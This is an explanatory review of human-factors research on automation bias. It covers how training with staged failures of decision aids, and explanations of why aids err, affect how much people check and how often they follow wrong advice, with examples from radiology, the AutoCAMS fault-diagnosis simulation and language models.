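# Correcting the belief that machines do not err: failure experience in training and explanations of why aids fail

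## The belief that machines do not err, and the mistakes it is blamed for

An automated aid alerts, diagnoses or recommends, while a person makes the decision. Examples include spell-checkers, cockpit warnings, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and chatbots when people ask them for advice. All of these make mistakes, and researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have known for decades that some users accept those mistakes without checking. One explanation they give is that these users believe machines rarely or never err. If that is right, changing the belief should make people check more and catch more errors. Trainers and experimenters have tried to change it, mostly in small laboratory studies of process control and, since 2025, in trials with language models.

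In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale that runs roughly from harmless to malignant. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers were also the most biased by it, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of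 bias, against 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The study behind these dramatic numbers has limitations. The trade site Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not testing radiologists without AI, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have done on those 12 cases unaided. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the answers.

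A smaller experiment does include the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some scans carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups are tiny, but the false findings themselves changed the less experienced readers' ratings.

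### What people expect of a machine

A person can follow a wrong suggestion without believing that the machine cannot be wrong. The infallibility belief, as used here, is the expectation that an aid is always or nearly always right, held without evidence about that particular aid. The radiologists in the mammography study had a little evidence, since they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. But that evidence was weak, because an aid that errs one time in ten will still produce such a run about a third of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35).

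*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment that measured people's beliefs about an aid before experience with it could change them. Students were about to look at 200 slides of terrain and say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Half expected help from a computer program and half from the answers of a previous participant. The instructions stated that the aid was not perfect. On average, the students predicted 14.19 errors from the program and 46.17 from the person, or about 93% and 77% accuracy. So the typical student thought the program was very good but not infallible, and much better than a fellow student, before seeing any evidence of how either performed.

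Researchers call the general expectation that machines do not err the perfect automation schema. A schema is a stored picture of how some kind of thing behaves. Researchers introduced the idea to explain a puzzling result. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* reports three experiments with nearly 275 students, who said they favoured automated aids over human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aid when it would have helped them. The schema would explain this if people who expect perfection take any visible error as a sign that the aid is broken and stop trusting it.

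That explanation has two parts, and *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure them separately. (Later papers usually credit the scale to Stephanie Merritt, a team member.) The high-expectations part measures how well a person thinks automation performs, and the all-or-none part measures whether they think it either works perfectly or does not work at all. In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. The two parts were largely unrelated. All-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after the aid erred, but high expectations were not. The team concluded that the two might be separate constructs, and that all-or-none thinking is closer to the original idea of the schema.

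Training with failures seems like a good way to correct the belief in people who expect a great deal of machines but can accept an error. All-or-none thinkers may respond to the same failures by ignoring the machine.

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that the 2015 scale has poor internal consistency, meaning that answers to items meant to measure the same thing do not correlate well. They wrote a more consistent version, which predicted people's trust-related judgements about as well as the old one. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) note that recent research contradicts earlier evidence for the schema.

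A related concept in communication research is the machine heuristic, which *Machine heuristic* (2024) defines as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, based on the assumption that machines perform better. People differ in how strongly they hold this assumption. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a factual claim in a tweet labeled as coming from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no overall difference to how accurate or credible people found the claim. It made a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, and only in an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everyone believes every machine is infallible.

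### Names for the mistakes

Misuse means relying on an aid when ignoring it would give a better result. For example, someone misuses a translation app by signing a lease based on its translation when a bilingual friend is available to help. Disuse means rejecting or ignoring an aid whose advice would have improved the result, as when a driver ignores a traffic app's detour and spends an hour in a jam. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

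Complacency means checking an aid less than its real reliability and the stakes call for. A shopkeeper who never looks over the stock counts from software that has miscounted before is complacent. Leaving a pocket calculator unchecked is not complacency, because calculators almost never make errors. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as sub-optimal monitoring and note that investigators have cited it in major transport and medical incidents.

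Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search and judgement. A person who reads the AI summary above the search results and never opens a page shows this bias, usually without coming to harm. When harm does occur, it takes two forms.

A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a driver follows a satnav's directions the wrong way down a one-way street. Dzindolet and colleagues open with a fatal example, the December 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia. The crew typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first beacon on the list it returned, which was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and flew into a mountainside.

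An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert. For example, a writer might send a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not flag it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and ran aground before the crew intervened. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for ordinary clinics.

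### When a check is worth making

How much should a wrong belief about reliability matter? A little arithmetic helps. Suppose a user believes that an aid is right with probability p. Checking a piece of advice costs C, in time or effort. If the advice is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d, and catching it saves a loss of L. The expected saving is the chance of an error times the chance of catching it times the loss, so checking pays when

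(1 − p) × d × L > C

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it fits Dzindolet and colleagues' description of a rational user, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses.

Take d = 0.9, L = 100 and C = 2. A user who believes that p = 1 sees no chance of error, so the left side is zero and the user never checks, however large L is. Telling such a user that lives are at stake therefore does not help, because it only raises L.

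Now suppose the aid's true reliability is 0.95. A check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5, which is more than the 2 lost by making it. A user who believes the aid is perfect, and so never checks, loses an average of 5 per case. A user who always checks loses an average of 2.5, with 2 from the check itself and 0.5 from errors it misses.

At a true reliability of 0.99, never checking becomes the better policy. A check now prevents an average loss of 0.9 but still adds a loss of 2, so never checking loses 1 per case and always checking loses 2.1. Someone convinced by a frightening training session that this aid is right only 90% of the time will check everything, and will do worse than someone who never checks because they wrongly believe the aid does not err.

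With these numbers, the break-even reliability is about 97.8%. The students who predicted 93% accuracy should therefore check the aid. If the loss is only 20, break-even drops to about 89%, and a user who believes the aid is 93% reliable will skip the check. If the aid is actually right only 75% of the time, skipping the check saves 2 but loses 4.5 on average, so overestimating reliability can do harm even when the user expects some errors.

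Any correction should therefore aim for accurate belief rather than the lowest possible trust. Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the aid's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

They also discuss specificity, meaning how far a person's trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. Specificity matters because aids fail more often in some cases than in others. Suppose an aid makes ten errors in a thousand cases, and eight of them fall in a hundred difficult cases that a user can learn to recognise. Checking everything is a waste, as the 0.99 example showed, but checking only the difficult cases makes sense because their error rate is 8% and a check is worth 7.2. A user who knows this can accept the good advice and catch most of the bad, which is discrimination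 and works better than any uniform level of suspicion.

The rule assumes that checking never leads a user to reject correct advice and that a check is likely to work. For a radiologist, checking means reading the image oneself, which beginners do less well. A low d would produce something like the pattern in the mammography study even among readers who knew that the AI could err, because they might have doubted it and still had no way to tell when it was wrong.

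### What a correction can aim at

The belief that machines do not err is only one possible cause of over-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues take three explanations from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka: people save effort by using the aid's answer as a shortcut, they regard the computer as an authority and think it more reliable, and they feel less responsible when a machine shares the work. The belief is part of the authority explanation. Correcting it would do little for a user who was saving effort, passing on responsibility, or not paying attention.

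Two findings suggest that the other causes are real. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert, which is hard to explain by a special faith in machines. In the soldier-spotting task, students' reliance on the program depended heavily on when they saw its answer. When they saw it before giving their own, misuse was more common than disuse, and the program's accuracy (60%, 75% or 90%) made no difference. In other experiments, students saw the program's answer only after committing to their own, and then chose whose answers would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the program was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

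Still, the belief is what training can most directly change, and there are three main ways to try. The first is failure experience, in which trainees encounter real or staged failures of the aid and notice them, which gives them their own evidence about p. The second is a fallibility explanation, which tells trainees why the aid errs or under what conditions, and might teach them which cases to check. The third is to tell them only that it errs. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons, displaying the probability of each output, and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

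A bare warning takes the least effort of these and is also the easiest to agree with while changing nothing, since "it can make mistakes" is true of an aid that errs once in ten times and of one that errs once in a million. The students who expected 93% accuracy had all received such a warning, so we cannot tell from their answers whether it lowered their expectations.

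## Letting trainees meet failures of the aid

Some trainers go further than a warning and let the aid fail while the trainee is using it. Experiments on this method mostly follow the same sequence. Trainees first learn to do the task by hand, because someone who cannot do it alone cannot check the aid. They then practise with the aid while the experimenters plant a few wrong answers and make sure the trainees notice them. Next, the trainees work with the aid through a long run of correct answers until it fails again. The experimenters look at how much the trainees checked the aid while it was right, and what they did when it was wrong.

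### A simulated spacecraft and its fault-finder

Much of the evidence comes from one computer simulation, AutoCAMS, which a team at the Berlin Institute of Technology adapted for these experiments. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, with five subsystems that keep variables such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within a safe range. Most of the time the operator only has to watch. Occasionally a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor breaks, and the operator has to diagnose the fault and order the right repair.

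When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis and a list of steps for dealing with it. The operator controls the affected subsystem by hand for a while and picks a repair order from a menu. A correct repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair does nothing and the operator has to find the real fault.

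The operator can get all the information needed to check AFIRA, but tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes appear only when clicked on, and each disappears after ten seconds. The operator must also write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol as fast as possible whenever it pops up. A check therefore takes a little clicking and a little attention.

Hiding the readings makes checking easy to measure, because the software logs every click. The researchers worked out which readings a person has to see in order to confirm each diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put the number at two to four for most faults. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering the repair:

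verification score = needed readings opened ÷ needed readings

Suppose AFIRA reports a leaking oxygen valve, and the operator needs to check the tank level, the flow rate and the oxygen graph to confirm it. An operator who opens only the tank level and the graph scores 0.67, and one who goes straight to the repair menu scores 0. Opening other readings does not raise the score.

The share of needed readings that people open is a better measure than a questionnaire about trust, because it records what they did and is related to the errors they go on to make. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 conference paper, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared students who spotted a false diagnosis by the aid, AFIRA, with students who followed it. On earlier faults, when AFIRA was still right, those who later spotted the error had opened 89% of the needed readings, and those who later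 followed it had opened 49%.

The score has two weaknesses. Clicking on a reading does not prove that anyone took it in, and about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had just opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The score also treats anything below 1 as complacency, which is stricter than the definition used here. If one reading already settles most of the doubt, a busy person may be right to stop there.

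### The founding experiment

Most later work on this training refers to an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008. They told all 24 participants that AFIRA might fail. During training, one group also encountered false diagnoses, while the other practised with an AFIRA that made no mistakes. Both groups then used AFIRA in a longer session, in which it eventually gave false recommendations.

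The participants who had encountered false diagnoses in training verified AFIRA's later diagnoses significantly more, but not all of them did so completely. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that this training is a suitable way to reduce the risk from complacency, though it might not eliminate that risk.

The effect on commission errors is much less certain. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants (five of 24) followed a wrong diagnosis. They add that these people had generally tended not to verify, that this tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail, and that few people made the error after checking everything. This suggests that meeting failures leads to more checking, which leads to fewer errors. But five errors are too few to show directly that the training reduced errors. If each group had 12 people, a split of four to one or more uneven would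 occur by chance almost a third of the time.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already presented results from this design at a conference in 2006. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary of that paper, students who met false diagnoses in training cross-checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur. The two papers share the same comparison and main result, and may well share the same 24 participants, so it is safest to count them as one experiment.

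In a sister experiment by the Berlin team, Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students, paid them €40 each and excluded one for not following the procedure. On the first day the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second they practised with AFIRA in three 20-minute units containing ten faults. Here the planted failures were missed alarms rather than false diagnoses, and for half of the students AFIRA failed to report two of the ten faults. To make sure these students noticed the omissions, the experimenters had them write down every fault they saw and told them after each unit how they had done. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an AFIRA that handled the first nine faults correctly, missed two later ones and misdiagnosed the last of the 14.

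None of these students had met a false diagnosis in training, although all had heard that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. On average, they opened 60% of the needed readings, and 74% of them followed the false diagnosis at the end.

That figure makes the founding experiment harder to interpret. Even if all five of its commission errors came from the group that had only heard a warning, that group's error rate would be 42% (again assuming 12 people per group). This is far below the 74% in a nearly identical set-up, among students who had similar training and the same kind of warning. The difference may be due to the particular fault, since some false diagnoses are easier to detect than others, or to chance, given the small samples. In either case, a percentage from one of these experiments can't be taken as the normal rate at which people follow a wrong diagnosis.

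### A larger test of the errors themselves

A later experiment in the same laboratory had enough participants for the researchers to learn more about commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey began with 88 engineering students who had learned to find faults by hand and passed a test of it. The students practised briefly with an AFIRA that was always right, but the experimenters told them that it was highly reliable, not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. This version of AFIRA carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

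For half of the students, AFIRA gave a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. It then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses, depending on the group, and ended with a false one. The other half saw the same sequence without the early failure. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen AFIRA fail before followed the final false diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once (4.5%).

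This is the best evidence that experiencing a failure prevents commission errors as well as increasing checking, but it is still weak. The difference would no longer be statistically significant if there had been one error fewer among the students who had not seen a failure and one more among those who had. The second experiment in Manzey and colleagues has the same research questions and the same conclusions about the causes of these errors, so it is probably a longer report of the same study and should not count as a second confirmation.

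The difference in checking was small. In the groups that had twenty correct diagnoses, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the needed readings and the others 92.0%. Both are far above the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment. One possible reason is the entry test, which kept out anyone who could not find faults alone.

These results seem to clash with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field that concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin experiments support this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, because some people who had experienced failures still followed wrong advice. But the findings on verification contradict the stronger reading, that training makes no difference.

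### Why a failure might teach more than a warning

In all the AutoCAMS comparisons, both groups heard a warning, so the warning cannot explain why one group checked more. Experiencing the failures must have had an additional effect, and there are several plausible explanations for it.

One explanation is that people notice a failure more than a sentence in the instructions. A student who has seen AFIRA identify the wrong valve as faulty knows that the aid makes mistakes, while a warning that failures may occur is easy to dismiss as a formality. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a position paper on language models, point out that people sometimes give too much weight to salient experiences. Staged failures may work partly for this reason, so they could increase checking but still leave people with an inaccurate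 idea of how often the aid fails.

A student who follows a false diagnosis also wastes the minute that the repair takes and has to keep the subsystem in range by hand for longer. This is only annoying, since the students received a fixed fee for completing the study. If people learn because a failure inconveniences them, a failure with painful consequences might teach them more than these experiments suggest.

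Meeting failures also gives trainees practice. When AFIRA is wrong, the trainee has to put its answer aside and find the fault by hand. Everyone had learned fault-finding on an earlier day, so the groups started with similar skills, but only one group practised using those skills against the aid's advice. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, this practice raises d, the chance that a check catches an error, while noticing failures lowers p, how reliable the user believes the aid to be.

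Another possible explanation is that the two groups saw different evidence of AFIRA's reliability. In the missed-alarm experiment, one group saw it handle ten out of ten faults and the other saw it handle eight out of ten. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a success rate from a few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the trials, which gives 11/12, or 92%, for the first group and 9/12, or 75%, for the second. In the earlier example with a loss of 20, checking was worthwhile only if reliability was below about 89%. At those stakes, it would be rational for the first group to skip the check and for the second to make it.

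If this is right, the experiments partly measure the harm done by flawless practice. A trainee who sees ten correct answers in a row, as in an ordinary demonstration of a good aid, learns that the aid does not err. Planting failures would then help by removing a misleading lesson that the training itself had added.

The two-group design cannot separate these explanations, because the students who met failures noticed the errors, suffered the consequences, got practice and saw evidence of how often AFIRA fails. Experimenters would need more groups. They could tell one group that AFIRA gets two faults in ten wrong, show another a recording of somebody else's failure, and let a third meet failures that AFIRA then corrects. If the group given the error rate checked as much as the group that met failures, trainers could tell trainees the rate instead of staging failures.

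Reichenbach and colleagues describe no feedback from an experimenter after the early failure, yet students who had met it made fewer errors later. So a trainer may not need to point out a failure that is obvious, as it is in AutoCAMS, where a wrong repair leaves the alarm light red. But a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may not find out for months, if ever. In work like that, somebody has to reveal the error, or the trainee will count it as another success.

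The share of failures in training matters as well. In the missed-alarm experiment, AFIRA failed on two of the 10 practice faults and three of the 14 in the working session, so practice gave the students a fairly accurate idea of how often it would fail. An aid at work might fail once in a thousand cases, which is more than a trainer can stage. Showing two failures in ten would suggest a far less reliable aid unless the trainer also gave the true rate.

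### Teams with an artificial pilot

All of these experiments involve one person, one aid and a wrong answer that the person can look up. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried something similar with teams. They put 60 people in 30 teams, each with two participants and a pilot, to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. One participant planned the route, the other took the photos, and both communicated with the pilot by text chat. The pilot was supposedly a computer program but was really a member of the research staff in another room, following a script. This arrangement, known as a Wizard of Oz set-up, let the researchers make the "program" fail whenever they liked.

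Ten teams received calibration training. They saw slides that described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes, with instructions to be persistent with it. During a 40-minute practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told the team to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. Ten control teams had neither the slides nor the staged delay. Another ten had coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by asking for and passing on important information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

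All the teams then flew five missions, with failures built into the last four. Three were failures of the pilot itself. In one, it kept asking for information that the team had already given, and in another, it flew at the wrong speed and height for the target. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack directed the drone towards an enemy position while the pilot sent messages that everything was on course.

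At the end of the day, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. Their answers had stayed about the same since the first mission, as one would expect if the failures surprised them less. But a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no effect of the training.

Teams whose practice had covered the pilot's unreliability overcame its failures no more often than the control teams did, and they were not significantly faster at photographing targets. Teams with coordination training did overcome significantly more failures than the control teams, although their practice had not covered the pilot's unreliability. Johnson and colleagues suggest that learning to distrust the pilot may not have helped because only the pilot could steer the drone, so a team that distrusted it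 could only keep trying or give up. They also acknowledge that 30 teams may have been too few to detect some effects.

The kind of failure also matters. When a pilot repeatedly asks the same question, people can see that it isn't working even if they don't believe machines are fallible. Only the cyberattack, which each team met once, closely resembled the false diagnoses in AutoCAMS, where the output looks right and someone has to check it against other information. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether failure experience makes people check plausible advice. It does suggest that when a failure is already obvious, practice in handling it helps more than lower expectations.

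Calibration training also combined a warning with a failure, and no group received only one of them, so even the effect on trust could have come from the slides alone.

### Showing people examples of mistakes

A simpler version of the method shows people examples of an aid's mistakes before they start using it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants played a naval commander who searched sonar images for mines with the help of a computer-vision system. The experimenter told them that the system was not entirely perfect and showed them four kinds of example: a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, an empty image it had correctly cleared, and an empty image in which it had reported a mine.

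An introduction like this takes minutes and can cover every type of error the aid makes, but it leaves out most of what a staged failure offers. Participants lose nothing by the mistakes and do not have to recover from them. Because the experimenter has already labelled each image, they also get no practice in spotting mistakes for themselves. The experiment does not show whether the examples changed anyone's behaviour, because it tested the effect of telling people in which direction the system tended to err.

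Simulators fall between examples and real use. Researchers have proposed using them to let drivers feel how a car's automated features behave on an icy road or just before a collision, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to overrule it. The idea comes from pilot training, which has long included emergencies too dangerous to stage in the air. Simulators would offer the practice that examples lack, but the proposal is not evidence that drivers would then check the system more.

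### Planting errors in a language model's answers

Staging failures is harder with language models than in AutoCAMS, a simulation in which each fault has one correct diagnosis and a known list of readings that confirm it. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that earlier research on overreliance mostly dealt with tasks with a clear standard for judging the answer. They also note that a model's fabricated facts appear in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. An obvious planted error would therefore prepare trainees poorly, because the errors that mislead people look like the rest of the answer.

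Some tasks would still suit the method. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. A law school could give students a model's memo with ten citations, two of them invented, and record what share of the citations they looked up before relying on the memo. That share would be a verification score much like the one in AutoCAMS. A model's advice about whether to change careers has no comparable list of items to check, so a trainer would struggle to say what a complete check was.

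## Whether learning about one kind of failure carries over to another

Suppose an aid fails to sound an alarm during training. The trainee could conclude that the alarm sometimes stays silent when something is wrong, and watch the instruments more closely. Or the trainee could conclude that the machine can be wrong, and start checking everything it produces, including its diagnoses. Only the second conclusion corrects a general belief that machines do not err. A trainee who draws the first may still trust the aid's other functions completely.

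If trainees meet false diagnoses in practice and then more false diagnoses at work, their behaviour doesn't show whether they learned to expect only that kind of failure or failures in general. To find out, experimenters have to train people with one kind of failure and test them with another.

### Missed alarms in training, a false diagnosis at work

Bahner and colleagues tested whether learning carries over in their missed-alarm experiment. About half of the students had experienced missed alarms during practice, while the rest had only heard a warning. Both groups later faced missed alarms and then a false diagnosis.

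To catch a fault that the alarm misses, an operator has to check the readings while everything seems fine. The researchers therefore counted how often students called up readings in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults. Students who had experienced missed alarms called up readings 19.06 times a minute, compared with 14.43 times for students who had only heard the warning.

The extra watching helped when AFIRA first missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before a reading left its safe range, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms. These percentages match eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, which would leave two of the 23 students uncounted. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even in such small groups.

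At the second missed alarm the groups were almost equal, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the working session as the others had learned from training. In some jobs, however, that lesson may come too late, because the first missed alarm may cause an accident.

None of this carried over to AFIRA's diagnoses. The false diagnosis was followed by 74% of students, split almost equally between the two groups. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because with 11 or 12 people per group the margin of error on the difference is roughly 35 percentage points either way. But the groups also showed no difference in verification scores, which draw on nine faults per student.

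Students who followed the false diagnosis had watched the quiet periods as closely as those who spotted that it was false, and had made no more omission errors. If a general faith in machines had caused both kinds of mistake, the same students should have tended to make both.

The earlier Berlin experiment, in which trainees met false diagnoses, showed the opposite pattern. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the quiet periods any more closely. The finding about quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Together with the planned test, it suggests that students in both experiments learned about the function they had seen fail.

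Another process-control experiment, with 45 participants, had a similar result over a longer interval. Participants trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair system that either was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults, or failed to detect them. A week later, they worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults encountered a wrong diagnosis.

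Part of the trouble may lie in wrong diagnoses themselves, since they led to many more errors in that experiment than missed faults did. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two at the first failure after a long run of correct advice, and wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. This makes sense because the operator has to find the right answer in both cases, but must first give up the wrong diagnosis if the aid has supplied one. A wrong diagnosis also comes with a true alarm, and the fact that something really is broken makes the rest of the message more believable.

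### Complying with an alarm and relying on silence

Research on simpler warning systems can help explain these results. Bahner and colleagues borrow Meyer's distinction between two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions while it is silent. Someone who leaves the building when the smoke detector goes off is complying with it, and someone who goes to sleep without checking the stove is relying on it.

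Deciding whether to trust a detector's alarms takes different evidence from deciding whether to trust its silence. Suppose a detector monitors a plant for 1,000 periods, 50 of which contain a fault. If it misses ten faults and raises no false alarms, all 40 of its alarms are genuine, but ten of its 960 silent periods contain a fault. Its user should act on every alarm at once and glance at the instruments between alarms. If it instead catches all 50 faults but also raises 50 false alarms, half its alarms are false and all 900 silent periods are safe. The user should then confirm each alarm before acting, but can relax when the detector is silent.

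The same reasoning applies to AFIRA's diagnoses, which users have to judge as well as its alarms. Students who met two missed alarms also saw AFIRA correctly diagnose all eight faults that it did detect. By Laplace's rule, they should estimate the diagnoses to be 90% reliable, close to the other group's 92%, even though their estimate for the alarms drops to 75%. If the students judged only by what they had seen, the two groups should have disagreed about how far to trust AFIRA when it gave no alarm, but hardly at all about its diagnoses, and they behaved accordingly.

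So the lack of carry-over need not be a failure of reasoning. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable, because people who can tell a weak function from a strong one can check where it is useful. But the students' high opinion of the diagnoses was based on eight or ten cases, and the warning that AFIRA could fail did not make up for the missing experience.

Researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), people searched a series of images for an enemy target, using recommendations from an aid whose reliability and type of error varied. Only a theory with more than one process of trust explained their behaviour. That supports the distinction between compliance and reliance, but one type of error may still affect both.

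### Distrust that spreads

Some experiments found much more carry-over than the Berlin ones. Bahner and colleagues contrast their results with a 1996 finding by Muir and Moray that distrust spreads between separate functions of a system. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall impression. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each part separately.

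With only two gauges, the worse aid made up half of the system, so perhaps people had good reason to distrust all of it. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never erred. Distrust still spread to the seven, whether the bad aid missed problems or raised false alarms. False alarms spread it more than misses did, in measures of both compliance and reliance.

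Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, found that loss of trust spread in a similar way after imagined failures. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight, either with the oxygen masks dropping by mistake or without that mishap. Those who imagined the mishap reported less trust in the masks and, on the whole, in the other automation aboard, including the autopilot and landing gear. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, which for some had a faulty low-fuel light. The fault also lowered trust in the car's other devices.

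People who said they felt negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, a pattern that resembles all-or-none thinking. These negative feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the first survey and 18% in the second. Age, gender, education and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss.

The participants were rating imaginary situations, though, and their inference may have been sensible. All they knew about the landing gear was that it was on an aircraft whose oxygen masks had malfunctioned, and an airline that neglects one system may neglect others.

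By contrast, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two studies from the 1990s by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem occasionally failed, and trust in it fell, but trust in the other two did not.

Heavy workload may help explain why distrust spread in some tasks and not in others, but it is a poor explanation by itself. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under heavy workload have little choice but to use all of the automation or none of it. However, distrust still spread when Rice and Geels removed the second task from a four-gauge version of the experiment, and the AutoCAMS students distinguished between AFIRA's functions even though they had two extra tasks to do.

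Time spent with the system fits the evidence better. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies that ran over several days, including the two by Lee and Moray, and note that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. The Berlin students had two four-hour sessions, whereas most of the studies that found spreading distrust gave people about an hour or less. People may first form one opinion of the whole machine and later form separate opinions of its parts, but Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this by varying the length of experience.

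The parts also differ in what they do. Eight aids that watch eight gauges all do the same job, and a user might reasonably take them for copies of one program with one set of flaws. Raising an alarm and naming the cause of a fault are different jobs, so being bad at one is weaker evidence of being bad at the other. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this explanation. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones that did the same job different colours, wing shapes and sizes, yet distrust spread among them as it did among identical drones.

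The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Most of the gauge studies tested whether an aid's failures damage trust in similar aids, while the Berlin experiments tested whether one kind of failure makes people alert to another kind in the same aid. After one alarm fails, a trainee could easily distrust every alarm in the building and still accept the next diagnosis without checking it.

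Lopez and colleagues' own experiment also gives reason not to read too much into people's ratings. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through voice assistants. After 12 rounds without failures, the living-room lighting began to fail 40% of the time. When each room had its own voice, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms barely changed. When the whole house had a single voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to about 65.

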